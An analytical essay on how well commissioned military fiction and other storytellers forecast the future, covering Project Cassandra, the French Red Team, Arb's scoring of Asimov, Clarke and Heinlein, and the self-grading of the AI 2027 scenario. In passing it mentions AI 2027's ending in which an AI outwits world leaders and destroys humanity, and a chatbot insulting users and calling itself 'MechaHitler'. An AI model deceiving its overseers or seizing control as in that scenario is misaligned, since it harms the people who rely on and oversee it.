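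Canada's story is the only one in the table whose date has passed. By 2005 the Canadian army had finished a long study of what the security environment might look like in 2025. Schroeder told Liptak that the scenarios existed only as "massive, complex reports" that were not much use, so the army hired him to turn them into a novella. In *Crisis in Zefra*, a squad of Canadian peacekeepers gets caught in a street battle and uses swarms of drones, sensors that detect threats and better body armour.

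The drones were a good prediction. Liptak also credits the story with foreseeing the trouble that mobile phones cause on a battlefield, years before phones were in widespread use. That is too generous, since mobile phones were already common in 2005, although smartphones came later. The mission was a weaker prediction. In 2025 Canada's largest force abroad was in Latvia, where it led a NATO brigade meant to deter Russia, and the country had very few peacekeepers anywhere. The story covers one squad's bad day in one city, not Canada's whole foreign policy, but a young officer who prepared mainly for Zefra would have prepared for the wrong kind of mission.

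Schroeder was popularising a study by other people, so much of the credit or blame for the predictions belongs to them. The army also had a story and a plain report based on the same research, which a fair test of the imagination claim needs, but there is no sign that anyone ran that test.

NATO's anthology came out in 2016. In the foreword, an American general listed inventions that fiction had described before they existed, such as aeroplanes, submarines and mobile phones, and hoped the new stories would do the same. The stories feature hijacked satellites, cyberattacks, robots and genetically modified soldiers. Hiltunen and colleagues analysed all 12 stories and found them somewhat similar. In response, they designed a "Military Science Fiction Scenario Card" to help writers produce more varied ones.

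Engberg-Pedersen (2026), a literary scholar, makes the same complaint about the wider genre, finding it striking how much the futures in recent military fiction resemble one another. The article, *Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste* in the Danish weekly *Weekendavisen*, opens with a workshop that Singer and Cole held in Florida in late summer 2022. Forty soldiers came to learn to write short stories about threats, and the best stories were to appear with the instructors' own fiction in an anthology for American special forces.

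That workshop may partly explain the similarity. Singer and Cole also wrote the British ministry's 2021 collection, and the British Army had commissioned "Automated Valor" from Cole. When the same two people write the stories and teach others to write them, different countries will probably worry about the same things. This weakens the claim about imagination, since a planner who has read three of these books may have met only one set of ideas. It also matters for accuracy, because similar stories will tend to be right or wrong together.

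### Project Cassandra

Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of comparative literature at Tübingen, thinks that novelists notice social tensions years before politicians are willing to discuss them. In December 2014 he wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, then the German defence minister, offering to put this idea to use. Oltermann (2021), in *At first I thought, this is crazy*, reports that after two years of talks the ministry paid for a pilot study, Project Cassandra, which was to show how literature could have predicted the war in Kosovo and the rise of Boko Haram, the Islamist group in Nigeria.

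In 2018 Wertheimer presented his findings on Kosovo. A 1983 play about Croatian fascists massacring their Serbian neighbours had caused a scandal, and in 1986 the Serbian Writers' Association expelled its non-Serbian members. In the following years stories of love or friendship between Serbs and Albanians disappeared, while revisionist historical novels multiplied. The war began in 1998. Carlo Masala, a professor who oversaw the ministry's data-based system for predicting crises, at first thought the idea was crazy. But he remembered from his work on Bosnia that marriages between people of different faiths had become rarer before the fighting there, and the change in the stories looked like a similar sign.

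The researchers already knew which country had gone to war when they identified this pattern. They could not show from this case how often writers quarrel, expel each other and publish nationalist novels without a war following.

The ministry had given the same pilot task to the Fraunhofer research organisation, which took a data-based approach. An anonymous official told Oltermann that Cassandra was simply better. Existing systems could predict a conflict a year or eighteen months ahead, while Cassandra promised five to seven years. The ministry extended the funding for two years and asked for a method for turning literary judgments into something a military planner could use.

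The researchers had expected to spend their time reading, but there were too many books in languages they didn't know. They considered having a computer search the texts for emotional words, but decided that it would miss irony and metaphor and find only what they had told it to look for. They instead studied how people had received each book. A state prize, a ban or an author fleeing abroad suggested that a book had dealt with a politically sensitive subject. Florian Rogge, a team member, says he skimmed no more than 30 novels during the whole project. Writers and critics from the regions, including the Nigerian novelist Wole Soyinka, supplied much of the information.

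This was a sensible use of a small budget, but it makes any success hard to explain. Well-connected Algerian novelists know a great deal about Algeria, so the team might have received the same warning by asking them directly whether they expected trouble, without referring to literature at all.

Each book got a risk score, the sum of nine indicators: the reach of its themes, censorship of the text, censorship of the author, media response, scandals about the text, scandals about the author, prizes for the text, prizes for the author, and narrative strategy. Each indicator was worth between −1 and +3 points, so the total could range from −9 to 27. A novel that told a conflict from both sides scored zero or −1 for narrative strategy, because the researchers thought such books could calm people down.

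The highest score among 300 books was 25, for Boualem Sansal's *2084*, an Algerian novel about an Islamist dictatorship. A 2018 thriller about violence in Algerian prisons and a growing protest movement scored 22, and *The Carcass Remover*, a novel about the Yugoslav wars without clear heroes or villains, scored 12. The team knew the scores were rough. Nobody could say whether a book with 24 points was twice as dangerous as one with 12, or whether a bad review abroad should count. Each score was also a sum of nine numbers, which treats a literary prize as being as alarming as a ban, and the team seems never to have tested the weights against cases in which nothing happened.

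Oltermann reports two successes. Wertheimer's team picked out Algeria as a region of interest two years before mass protests broke out there in February 2019 and eventually forced President Abdelaziz Bouteflika to resign. Other analysts had generally classed the country as stable. In late 2019, Wertheimer told the ministry that Azerbaijan had been sending anti-Armenian books to libraries in Georgia and seemed to be stepping up its propaganda. Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, and about 6,000 people died in six weeks.

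The Algerian case is weaker than it sounds. Julian Schlicht, whose job was to turn the team's judgments into data, joined in September 2019, seven months after the protests began, so the scores for Algerian novels can't have warned of the protests. In 2017 the team had only an interest in Algeria, which is much vaguer than a forecast. The protests were also largely peaceful, while the project was supposed to warn of violent conflict. If predicting mass protest counts as a success, the researchers had more ways of being right than the project's description suggests.

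Wertheimer did warn about Azerbaijan before the event, but Azerbaijan and Armenia had been in conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh since the late 1980s and had fought a four-day war there in 2016, so the base rate of fighting was high. The warning also came only about a year ahead. The ministry official said that existing data systems could already give that much notice, and that Cassandra was attractive because it promised five to seven years.

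The lead times vary in other ways too. The Global Ethic Institute, which hosted the project, gives the project's horizon as three to five years. The Serbian evidence came more than a decade before the war in Kosovo. Oltermann also cites a rise after 2010 in novels about Kuwait's stateless Bidoon minority as an early sign of a crackdown on protesters in 2019. A forecaster allowed anywhere from one to twelve years will be right much more often than one who has to name a date.

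The ministry ended Cassandra in late 2020. This surprised the researchers, who had met the formal requirements and come in almost £34,000 under budget. Some people blamed the pandemic, and others blamed the routine transfer of a supportive officer to Moscow. One official wondered whether Cassandra might have made the far more expensive data programmes look bad. The ministry said only that it had appreciated the innovative approach, so its decision is not evidence that the method failed.

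### What two successes are worth

No published account of Cassandra gives the number of countries it flagged or the number of warnings that were not followed by violence. The institute does list seven studies. The team had analysed Serbia and Kosovo, Boko Haram, the Biafra conflict in Nigeria, and Algeria, and was working on Kosovo again, the Caucasus and the Sahel. At least two of the studies covered past events, and for the others the list does not record whether the team expected violence.

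An example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose two teams watch the same 40 countries for three years, and serious conflict breaks out in eight of them, a base rate of 20%. The first team flags four countries and the second flags 20, and each team gets two right.

| | Cautious team | Anxious team |
|---|---|---|
| Countries flagged | 4 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | 2 | 18 |
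| Conflicts missed | 6 | 6 |
| Correct warnings expected by chance | 0.8 | 4 |
| Score with chance removed | 0.13 | −0.09 |

Picking 20 of the countries at random would get four right on average, so the anxious team did worse than chance. A newspaper could still write the same admiring article about both teams. The last row uses the correction that Gilbert applied to Finley's tornado forecasts, in which a score of zero means no skill.

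Even the cautious team's two correct warnings out of four are weak evidence of skill, because someone who picked four of the 40 countries at random would get at least two right about 17% of the time. If the forecasts covered seven years instead of three, and conflicts broke out at the same rate, about 41% of the countries would have one, and random picks would get roughly two out of four right.

Cassandra might have resembled the cautious team, because its researchers looked at only a few regions and so can't have raised dozens of false alarms. But they chose those regions partly because the regions already seemed troubled, which raises the base rate. A fair test would compare their warnings with those of someone who read only the news.

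Wertheimer has continued to promote the method. The slides in *Project Cassandra* (Wertheimer, 2024) include a Tom Clancy plot in which a Russian leader takes back Crimea, alongside a newspaper's question, "If Tom Clancy knew, why not the EU?" They also include Vladimir Sorokin's novel about an isolated Russia in 2027 and a 2012 Azerbaijani novel whose sympathy for Armenians made its author a public enemy. These are good examples of writers noticing something, but they were found after the wars in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, and the slides don't list novels that would have misled a forecaster.

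### Is it enough to unsettle planners?

The people who run these programmes would say they shouldn't be judged by how many predictions come true. Project Cassandra states on its website that "Literature is not clairvoyance" and that it wants to show potentials, not predict events. At a 2021 conference that Sprenger covered for Defense News, Chiva said Red Team's goal was to scare traditional experts into thinking about how they would adapt. Frank Sauer, a defence researcher in Munich, told Sprenger that such fiction is meant to light up "dark corners" of what is possible, because forecasts that stay close to present trends have proved inadequate.

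This defence is fair for Red Team, whose organisers rejected probability from the start. It would be unfair to judge *P-Nation* wrong in 2040 because no floating nation exists. The defence is weaker for Cassandra, which calls itself an "early warning system" on the same web page. The German ministry extended Cassandra's funding because the project promised to detect conflicts earlier than computers could, and a false alarm from such a system does harm even if it makes people think.

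Michaud (2025), in *The French army's Red Team program*, argues that the French stories are meant to help prevent the futures they describe, which he calls "dysperformativity". The writers imagine a danger so that the military can react and prevent it. Michaud also asks whether such a paradoxical view of the future is a good basis for strategy in an organisation that has to be efficient and practical.

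Under this argument, the writers foresaw any threat that appears and prevented any that doesn't, so no outcome could count as a failure. But a story can prevent a threat only if somebody acts on it, and an investigator can check whether anyone did. Fayet and Férey found in 2023 that the scenarios had not reached much of the ministry, so it would be hard to credit Red Team with averting much, at least up to then.

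Comparing readers of the Red Team scenarios with officers who read an ordinary report would show whether the scenarios unsettled anyone. Praise from colleagues is weaker evidence, because people who enjoyed an afternoon with novelists and illustrators could easily overestimate how much it broadened their thinking.

A more serious objection is that the customer decides how unsettling the stories may be. Sangar (2025) argues in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* that the French scenarios show civilian institutions failing and only the armed forces able to hold the country together. The first collection became a bestseller, and some journalists said it felt close to current events. Sangar worries that readers will come to accept a larger political role for the military, in a country where retired generals warned of civilisational collapse in a 2021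 open letter.

*Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*, Sangar's main example, only partly fits this reading. Its soldiers act on European Union orders, struggle to persuade the public that their presence is legitimate, and then work alongside the previous authorities. Sangar also infers the effect on readers from the stories' content and press coverage, without measuring anyone's opinions. But the narrower point seems right that an army asking for stories about its future tasks will get stories that give it a role. The army is unlikely to hear that the best answer to safe spheres is a law, a better school system or leaving people alone.

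The writers' omissions also show the limits of commissioned fiction. The published French stories have no named enemies and, judging by their summaries, no minister who ignores a good warning and no supplier that refuses to let the military use its software as it likes. Nobody necessarily forbade these subjects, since writers briefed by the armed forces will mostly hear about problems the armed forces already recognise. The 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows that serious problems can also arise elsewhere.

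Secrecy makes all this harder to judge. In April 2021 Chiva said that all of that year's topics were classified, and gave a good reason: "We don't want to expose our vulnerabilities or give ideas to our opponents." The secret scenarios may name real adversaries, deal with AI in detail and have already changed French plans, or they may be no better than the public ones. Outsiders see only what the ministry chose to release, and a ministry that wants to look modern and open has reasons to release the most striking stories.

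Classified scenarios can still be scored for accuracy. Officials with the right clearance could turn each scenario into questions with deadlines, ask the writers and a few ordinary analysts for probabilities, and store the answers securely. Later they could publish the scores without the scenarios. This would suit RADAR better than it would have suited Red Team, because "France Fiction" is set in 2034, when many of the officials who commissioned it will still be working.

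## Predictions that have been systematically scored

No defence ministry appears to have published scores for the stories it paid for, but researchers have graded two other sets of predictions by storytellers one by one. Arb Research, a small consultancy, graded predictions that three famous science fiction writers made in essays and interviews. *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superhuman AI, contains dated forecasts that its writers have since graded themselves.

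### What Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein got right

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned the Arb study because of a common reply to his claim that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The reply, which he credits to the economist Tyler Cowen, is to ask how well past thinkers predicted the future, without selecting only those famous for having been right.

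In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted people who were famous for something other than their predictions. He vaguely remembered hearing of science fiction's "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. This guards well, though not perfectly, against hindsight selection, because a novelist whose futures soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to stay famous.

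Arb spent about eight weeks on the work. It collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, and used software and manual reading to find predictions in them. It dropped predictions unrelated to technology. Contractors helped score the hundreds that remained as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or ambiguous, a category that included near misses. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

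Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on what people knew when the writer made it. A prediction rated 1 was already common knowledge, and a 2 was the expert consensus. A 3 was speculative but in line with existing trends, a 4 went beyond those trends or was unusually detailed, and a 5 was prescient, with no existing trend to support it.

Arb did not use novels or short stories, so the study tests whether science fiction writers can forecast, not whether their stories do. Clarke's book *July 20, 2019* is a partial exception, because parts of it describe the future as if from inside it. Arb's spreadsheet includes a character who began "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002 at the age of 92, and a passing reference to teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers", which seem to be flying cars. Arb scored both as wrong, but two details are too few to draw conclusions about stories.

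The table uses Karnofsky's counts of predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column is a stricter calculation from the same numbers.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving out ambiguous cases | Hit rate, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

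Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all more accurate about what technology would be able to do than about how it would affect the economy or culture. On technology alone, Asimov got 73% right, Clarke 51% and Heinlein 41%, excluding ambiguous cases. If ambiguous cases count as wrong, those figures fall to 48%, 43% and 35%.

Karnofsky thinks this record is fine. He is most impressed by Asimov, who correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars and that people would study documents and read book passages on a telephone screen. Asimov also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds Clarke solid but harder to judge. He considers Heinlein unserious, because only one of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions with a clear result came true, and his successes included predictions such as that nobody would travel through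 time. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), is slightly less favorable, concluding that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

### The case for a harsher reading

The writers' records look much better when the ambiguous cases are left out. Some of those cases are near misses, and anyone who had acted on one would still have acted on a wrong prediction. Others are unclear, so counting every ambiguous case as wrong is too strict. The fairest figure for each writer probably lies between the two columns.

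A bigger problem is that many of the predictions scored as correct hardly predict anything. In the spreadsheet of Clarke's predictions, the item closest to military AI is from 1986. He wrote that the armed forces had been given millions of dollars for robots, so "we should start worrying about a higher level of values". Arb scored this as right, with the note "almost too vague to mean anything", but it is advice and can't turn out right or wrong. Arb also credited Clarke for saying in 1986 that nearly every American home would have some kind of video player, a prediction Arb rated as the expert consensus.

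Missing dates can also cause a prediction to be unfairly marked wrong. In 1960 Clarke wrote that the time would certainly come when surgeons could operate "a world away from their patients". He gave no year, so Arb's method assigned a deadline of 1997, and the prediction was scored as wrong.

The difficulty ratings are less useful than they appear, because the judges knew how everything had turned out and may have rated predictions as more difficult when they had come true. Difficult predictions should come true less often than easy ones, but 58% of Clarke's difficult predictions were right, against 45% of the others. The judges gave a difficulty of 4 out of 5 to his prediction that space exploration would make "no tangible progress" from 1973 to 1993, and they scored it as right, although two American spacecraft had landed on Mars in 1976. Clarke published the prediction in 1986, when most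 of that period was already over. Karnofsky's totals exclude this item because it extended only seven years ahead, but the same judges rated the rest.

The small number of predictions is another reason for caution. On Karnofsky's strictest test, which keeps only difficult technology predictions with a definite date, Asimov got five of six right (83%). Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in nine.

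A different judge would also have produced different scores. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an OpenAI model find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded. Their scores matched on seven of the ten predictions that both had identified, even after Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions several times to bring its generally harsher scores closer to Arb's.

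Karnofsky compares the three writers with professional futurists. According to a 2002 assessment, about 45% of the predictions in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a famous product of 1960s think-tank forecasting, were right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, but his predictions for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right. Different people graded these sets by different rules, so the percentages can't be used to rank the forecasters. Still, there is no sign in these results that writing novels makes someone a better or worse forecaster than running a think tank.

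A more basic limit for military planning is that Arb excluded everything unrelated to technology, including whatever the three men wrote about alliances, coups and the causes of wars. It also did not try to record how confident they were, so Brier scores cannot be calculated, and a planner could not have told the good 40% from the rest in advance.

Some of Clarke's wrong predictions have also become more plausible over time. In 1986 he wrote that engineers were working on "computers that program computers", and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain when such machines came on the market. Arb scored this as wrong for 2019. A hit rate counts it as a miss, just like the flying cars, although Clarke's main mistake was probably the date.

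### A story with a timetable

*AI 2027* allows a better test of timing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a successful competitive forecaster, published it with several colleagues in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that speed up its own research. During 2027 the agents progress from automating all of the company's programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically everything. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is close behind. In one of the story's two endings, the AI outwits the world's leaders and destroys humanity.

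*AI 2027* acknowledges that much of its story is guesswork and compares it to the US military's war games over Taiwan. Its introduction argues that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". It also cites an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote alone in August 2021. By its account, that scenario got many things wrong but foresaw American export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before answering, all more than a year before ChatGPT. That record is weak evidence, since the 2021 scenario is well known largely because parts of it came true. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a fairer test because readers could start checking it on the day it appeared.

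*AI 2027* is an unusual kind of fiction. It has a plot, but its characters are companies, governments and AI models, and many of its numbers come from extending existing trends. If its revenue figures turn out to be right, that may be because the trends continued rather than because the story helped predict them. The plot matters more for predicting what the companies and governments do with the technology.

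### How the pace multiplier works

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate a pace multiplier for each number rather than simply marking it right or wrong. The multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted, so 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

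The value of the leading company is a simple example. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. In whole months the calculation is

pace multiplier = time the story allowed ÷ time it really took = 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33

so on this measure the world moved at about a third of the story's speed. Revenue went the other way. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the scenario had predicted $18 billion.

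The authors then grouped the predictions into categories, so that no single subject would dominate, averaged the multipliers, and concluded that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Without the grouping, the mean across the 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors prefer the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they think other measures are better indicators of how capable AI is becoming.

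They used the result to correct the story's dates. The rapid part of the story begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's speed, those 21 months become 32, which moves the beginning to about December 2027. Superintelligence arrives in the story at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. Those 33 months become 51, which moves it to the middle of 2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so their final dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

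This is a sensible way to use a story that is partly wrong, but it assumes that events will keep happening in the same order, only later. It also has no baseline for comparison. A multiplier of 0.65 means that the forecast rate of progress was about one and a half times the actual rate. A sceptic who had predicted no progress in 2025 would have been much further off, but someone who had drawn a slightly flatter trend line would have done better without writing a story.

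### Who does the grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and had a good deal of discretion in doing so. The grade can depend heavily on which reported score is used, as it does for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix real software bugs. The story predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the best real score at 74.5%, a rise of less than a fifth of the predicted gain, and call progress surprisingly slow. (Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic about this test.) *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, lists the same model at 80% in August and a newer one at 82% at the end of September, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores probably come from runs that used extra computing power.

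In this case the authors graded themselves more harshly than an outsider did. They also disclosed an error in their published graph of "time horizons", the length of programming task AI can complete, measured by how long it would take a person. In their grading, they reported that real progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but 1.04 times the pace of the curve their model should have produced. Readers in 2025 saw only the faster curve, so 0.66 is the fairer figure for the scenario as published.

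Uplift, or how much AI speeds up programming and research, was also behind, mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how useful AI had been at the start. A randomised trial by METR, a research group that tests AI models, had found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The project told a reader that the lower estimate "arguably" makes the grading too harsh, because there was real progress during the year from a lower starting point. However, the original estimate was part of the forecast, and it was wrong.

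The authors judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. The story accurately describes mid-2025 as a time when AI assistants that can order a burrito struggle to find regular users, while programming agents quietly start to change the profession. By September 2025, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

Many of these predictions were easy, though. The "mid-2025" chapter describes a time only two or three months after publication, when early versions of both kinds of agent were already on sale. A long passage explains that AI companies train their models to follow a written specification of good behaviour. The authors concede that this was already true at publication and that, "as predictions go, this was an easy one". At least one less obvious prediction may have failed. In the story, there are no further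 public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted and threatened users. But in July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a potential counterexample and leave it unresolved, because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

Independent checks are of limited help. An online tracker unaffiliated with the authors follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The 27 that were confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of the total, 61% if the untestable predictions are excluded, and 87% if the "emerging" ones are excluded too. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26% of the total. The person who runs the tracker also checks its verdicts against the authors' own gradings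 where possible, so the verdicts are not fully independent.

Most of the technical developments in the tracker came later than predicted, but AI's ability to find unknown security flaws in software arrived about a year early, a difference that an average hides. If dangers arrive before the abilities that were supposed to produce them, the story has the order of events wrong as well as their speed, and multiplying its timeline by a constant cannot correct the order.

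### From 65% to "2027 after all"

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August. They found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them, and took 75% as their working figure. At that rate, they would expect AI to take over programming at the leading company in mid-2027.

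The rise from 65% does not mean that AI sped up by that much, because the newer average covers a different set of predictions. It excludes older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. It also excludes the predictions about computing power in late 2025, which had mostly gone well, so it is hard to tell which way the changes moved the average. Grading the same list of questions every time would have avoided this problem.

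Their biggest error in August was about public opinion. They had expected AI to become a much more prominent issue for the public, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since AI seems to them far more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but letting forecasters replace a measure after seeing the result makes it easy to score a wrong prediction as correct.

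Other numbers have been more accurate. In the story, the leading company has revenue of $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is a rate of $68 billion a year.

By December 2026, 20 months after publication, the world had covered about 15 months of the plot at 75% of the story's speed, which puts it at about July 2026 in the story. The range of 70–90% would put it between June and October. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published a further update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

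Kokotajlo had revised his forecast in both directions in the year before that title appeared. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had moved it back. In February his median date for the full automation of programming was 2029. By the summer, according to an interview summary by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, he expected the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. These milestones differ slightly, but it is clear enough that his forecast moved away from the story's date and then back towards it.

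### The likeliest year and the median

The reported retreat was partly a misunderstanding, because the authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published the story. They have said that 2027 was closer to what most of them considered the single most likely year. In the story, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, while Lifland's median forecast for that milestone was 2030.

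The most likely year and the median year can differ because delays have no upper limit. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 6% chance in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 46% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median. The forecaster also sees a 74% chance that the breakthrough won't have happened by the end of 2027. A story that sets the breakthrough in 2027 is therefore probably too early by its author's estimate, even though no other single year is more likely.

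Building a plot one step at a time makes this worse. Suppose a story has five developments, each of which can begin only when the previous one is finished. Each will most likely take four months, but the average is six because some will be delayed. A writer who gives every step its most likely duration will finish the story in 20 months, while the real sequence will take 30 on average. The pace multiplier would be 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, even though the writer judged the most likely duration of every step correctly. This may partly explain why events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. The same effect would apply to any story in which each event leads to the next without delay, including most war novels.

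The authors can fairly ask critics to judge them on their published medians, but as a forecasting tool *AI 2027* has to be judged by what its readers are likely to take from it. Officials who read it mostly remember the story, and its title contains a year.

### Machines on schedule, governments not

The 65% and 75% figures are based on quantities that can grow quickly or slowly, such as revenue, computing power and test scores. Most of the strategic plot consists of events that either happen or don't, such as a government taking control of its AI companies, and an event that never happens has no speed to measure. The headline figures therefore provide almost no information about the parts of the story that matter most to a defence ministry.

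| Prediction | Date in the story | What had happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical and commercial* | | | |
| Best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Late |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Late |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| *Strategic* | | | |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0–2 months | Wrong |
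| Best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months on one index | Roughly right |
| China brings its AI projects together under the state | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Wrong so far |
| Leading company is secure against criminal hackers and insiders | 2026 | Not by August 2026 | Wrong so far |
| China steals the leading American model | February 2027 | Not yet due | Untested |
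| US government sets up formal oversight of the company | Autumn 2027 | Not yet due | Untested |

Only four of the strategic predictions in the table have come due, and one of them was roughly right. That is a small sample, and China's government could still act later than predicted. But the strategic predictions have so far been less accurate than the technical ones, and *Ghost Fleet* likewise identified trends better than it predicted what governments would do about them.

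*AI 2027* overestimated the leading company's advantage. It put OpenBrain's competitors 3–9 months behind, but by February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the top American company led by only 0–2 months. A reader commented on the project's post that it didn't name this company, and that no company was clearly ahead any more because each was better at different things. If the reader is right, the corrected figure still wrongly assumes that there is a single leader.

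One company's long lead matters to the plot because Chinese spies then know what to steal, American officials know whom to call, and a single board can decide whether to slow down. If several companies were almost level, a decision to stop at one of them would change much less, and thieves would have several places to try. The story form probably encouraged this error. AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and a plot with one main company is far easier to follow than one with four.

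In *AI 2027*, Washington and the fictional company OpenBrain grow steadily closer as the Pentagon gives the company contracts and officials take a larger part in its decisions. The Pentagon did come to depend on a leading AI company, Anthropic, but declared it a supply-chain risk in early 2026. A reader of *AI 2027* would have been well prepared for government interest in the leading laboratories, but not for an attempt to drive one of them out of defence work.

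The authors' assessment of their China predictions was mixed. They were about right on how far Chinese models lag, and in August they still thought the scenario's 12% estimate for China's share of the world's AI computing power was reasonable. Analysts can track both quantities from month to month. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and puts computing power first. That required a political decision, and as far as the authors could tell in August, nobody had made it.

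The next big strategic event in the story is the theft of OpenBrain's model, 22 months after publication. If real events move at 75% of the story's speed, the theft would happen in September 2027. Even then, outsiders may struggle to score the prediction, because the company may not know its model was stolen and the government that stole it will not say so.

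## Experiments on how stories change judgments of probability

An officer who reads a new war novel can't wait decades to see how accurate it proves, and has to judge from the text how likely the story is. Psychologists have studied judgments like this since the 1970s, mostly with minimal stories of only a sentence or two, such as a cause and its result.

### Ten likely steps

The conjunction rule states that two events are never more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all:

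P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future that contains both events A and B also contains A, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. This holds even when A makes B almost certain, because P(A and B) equals P(A) multiplied by the probability of B given A, which can't exceed 1.

A long plot can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Suppose a novel has ten steps, from a collision at sea to the fall of a capital, and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, but a reader who goes through it chapter by chapter will find every step plausible. For the whole plot to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

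People also make the opposite error, underestimating the chance of failure when a plan can fail in many ways. If an attack depends on twenty systems, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. (Real failures often share a cause, such as a storm, which makes both days with no failures and days with several failures more common.) Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, warn that judging by scenarios favours the success of a plan made of likely steps over its failure, which can come about in many unlikely ways. Novels about surprise attacks invite both errors. Jacobsen's complaint that the Chinese plan in *2034* meets almost no friction concerns the second.

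### The forecasters in Istanbul

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named the conjunction fallacy, tested whether professionals commit it when judging world politics. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work.

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group, which didn't see that question, estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Tversky and Kahneman had given 245 Canadian students similar pairs of questions in April 1982, including one about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people.

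| Outcome in 1983 | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47%, with an invasion of Poland |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| Deadly flood in North America | Students | 2.2% | 3.1%, after a California earthquake |

The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate. In all three cases, the more detailed version received the higher estimate, when it should have received a lower or equal one.

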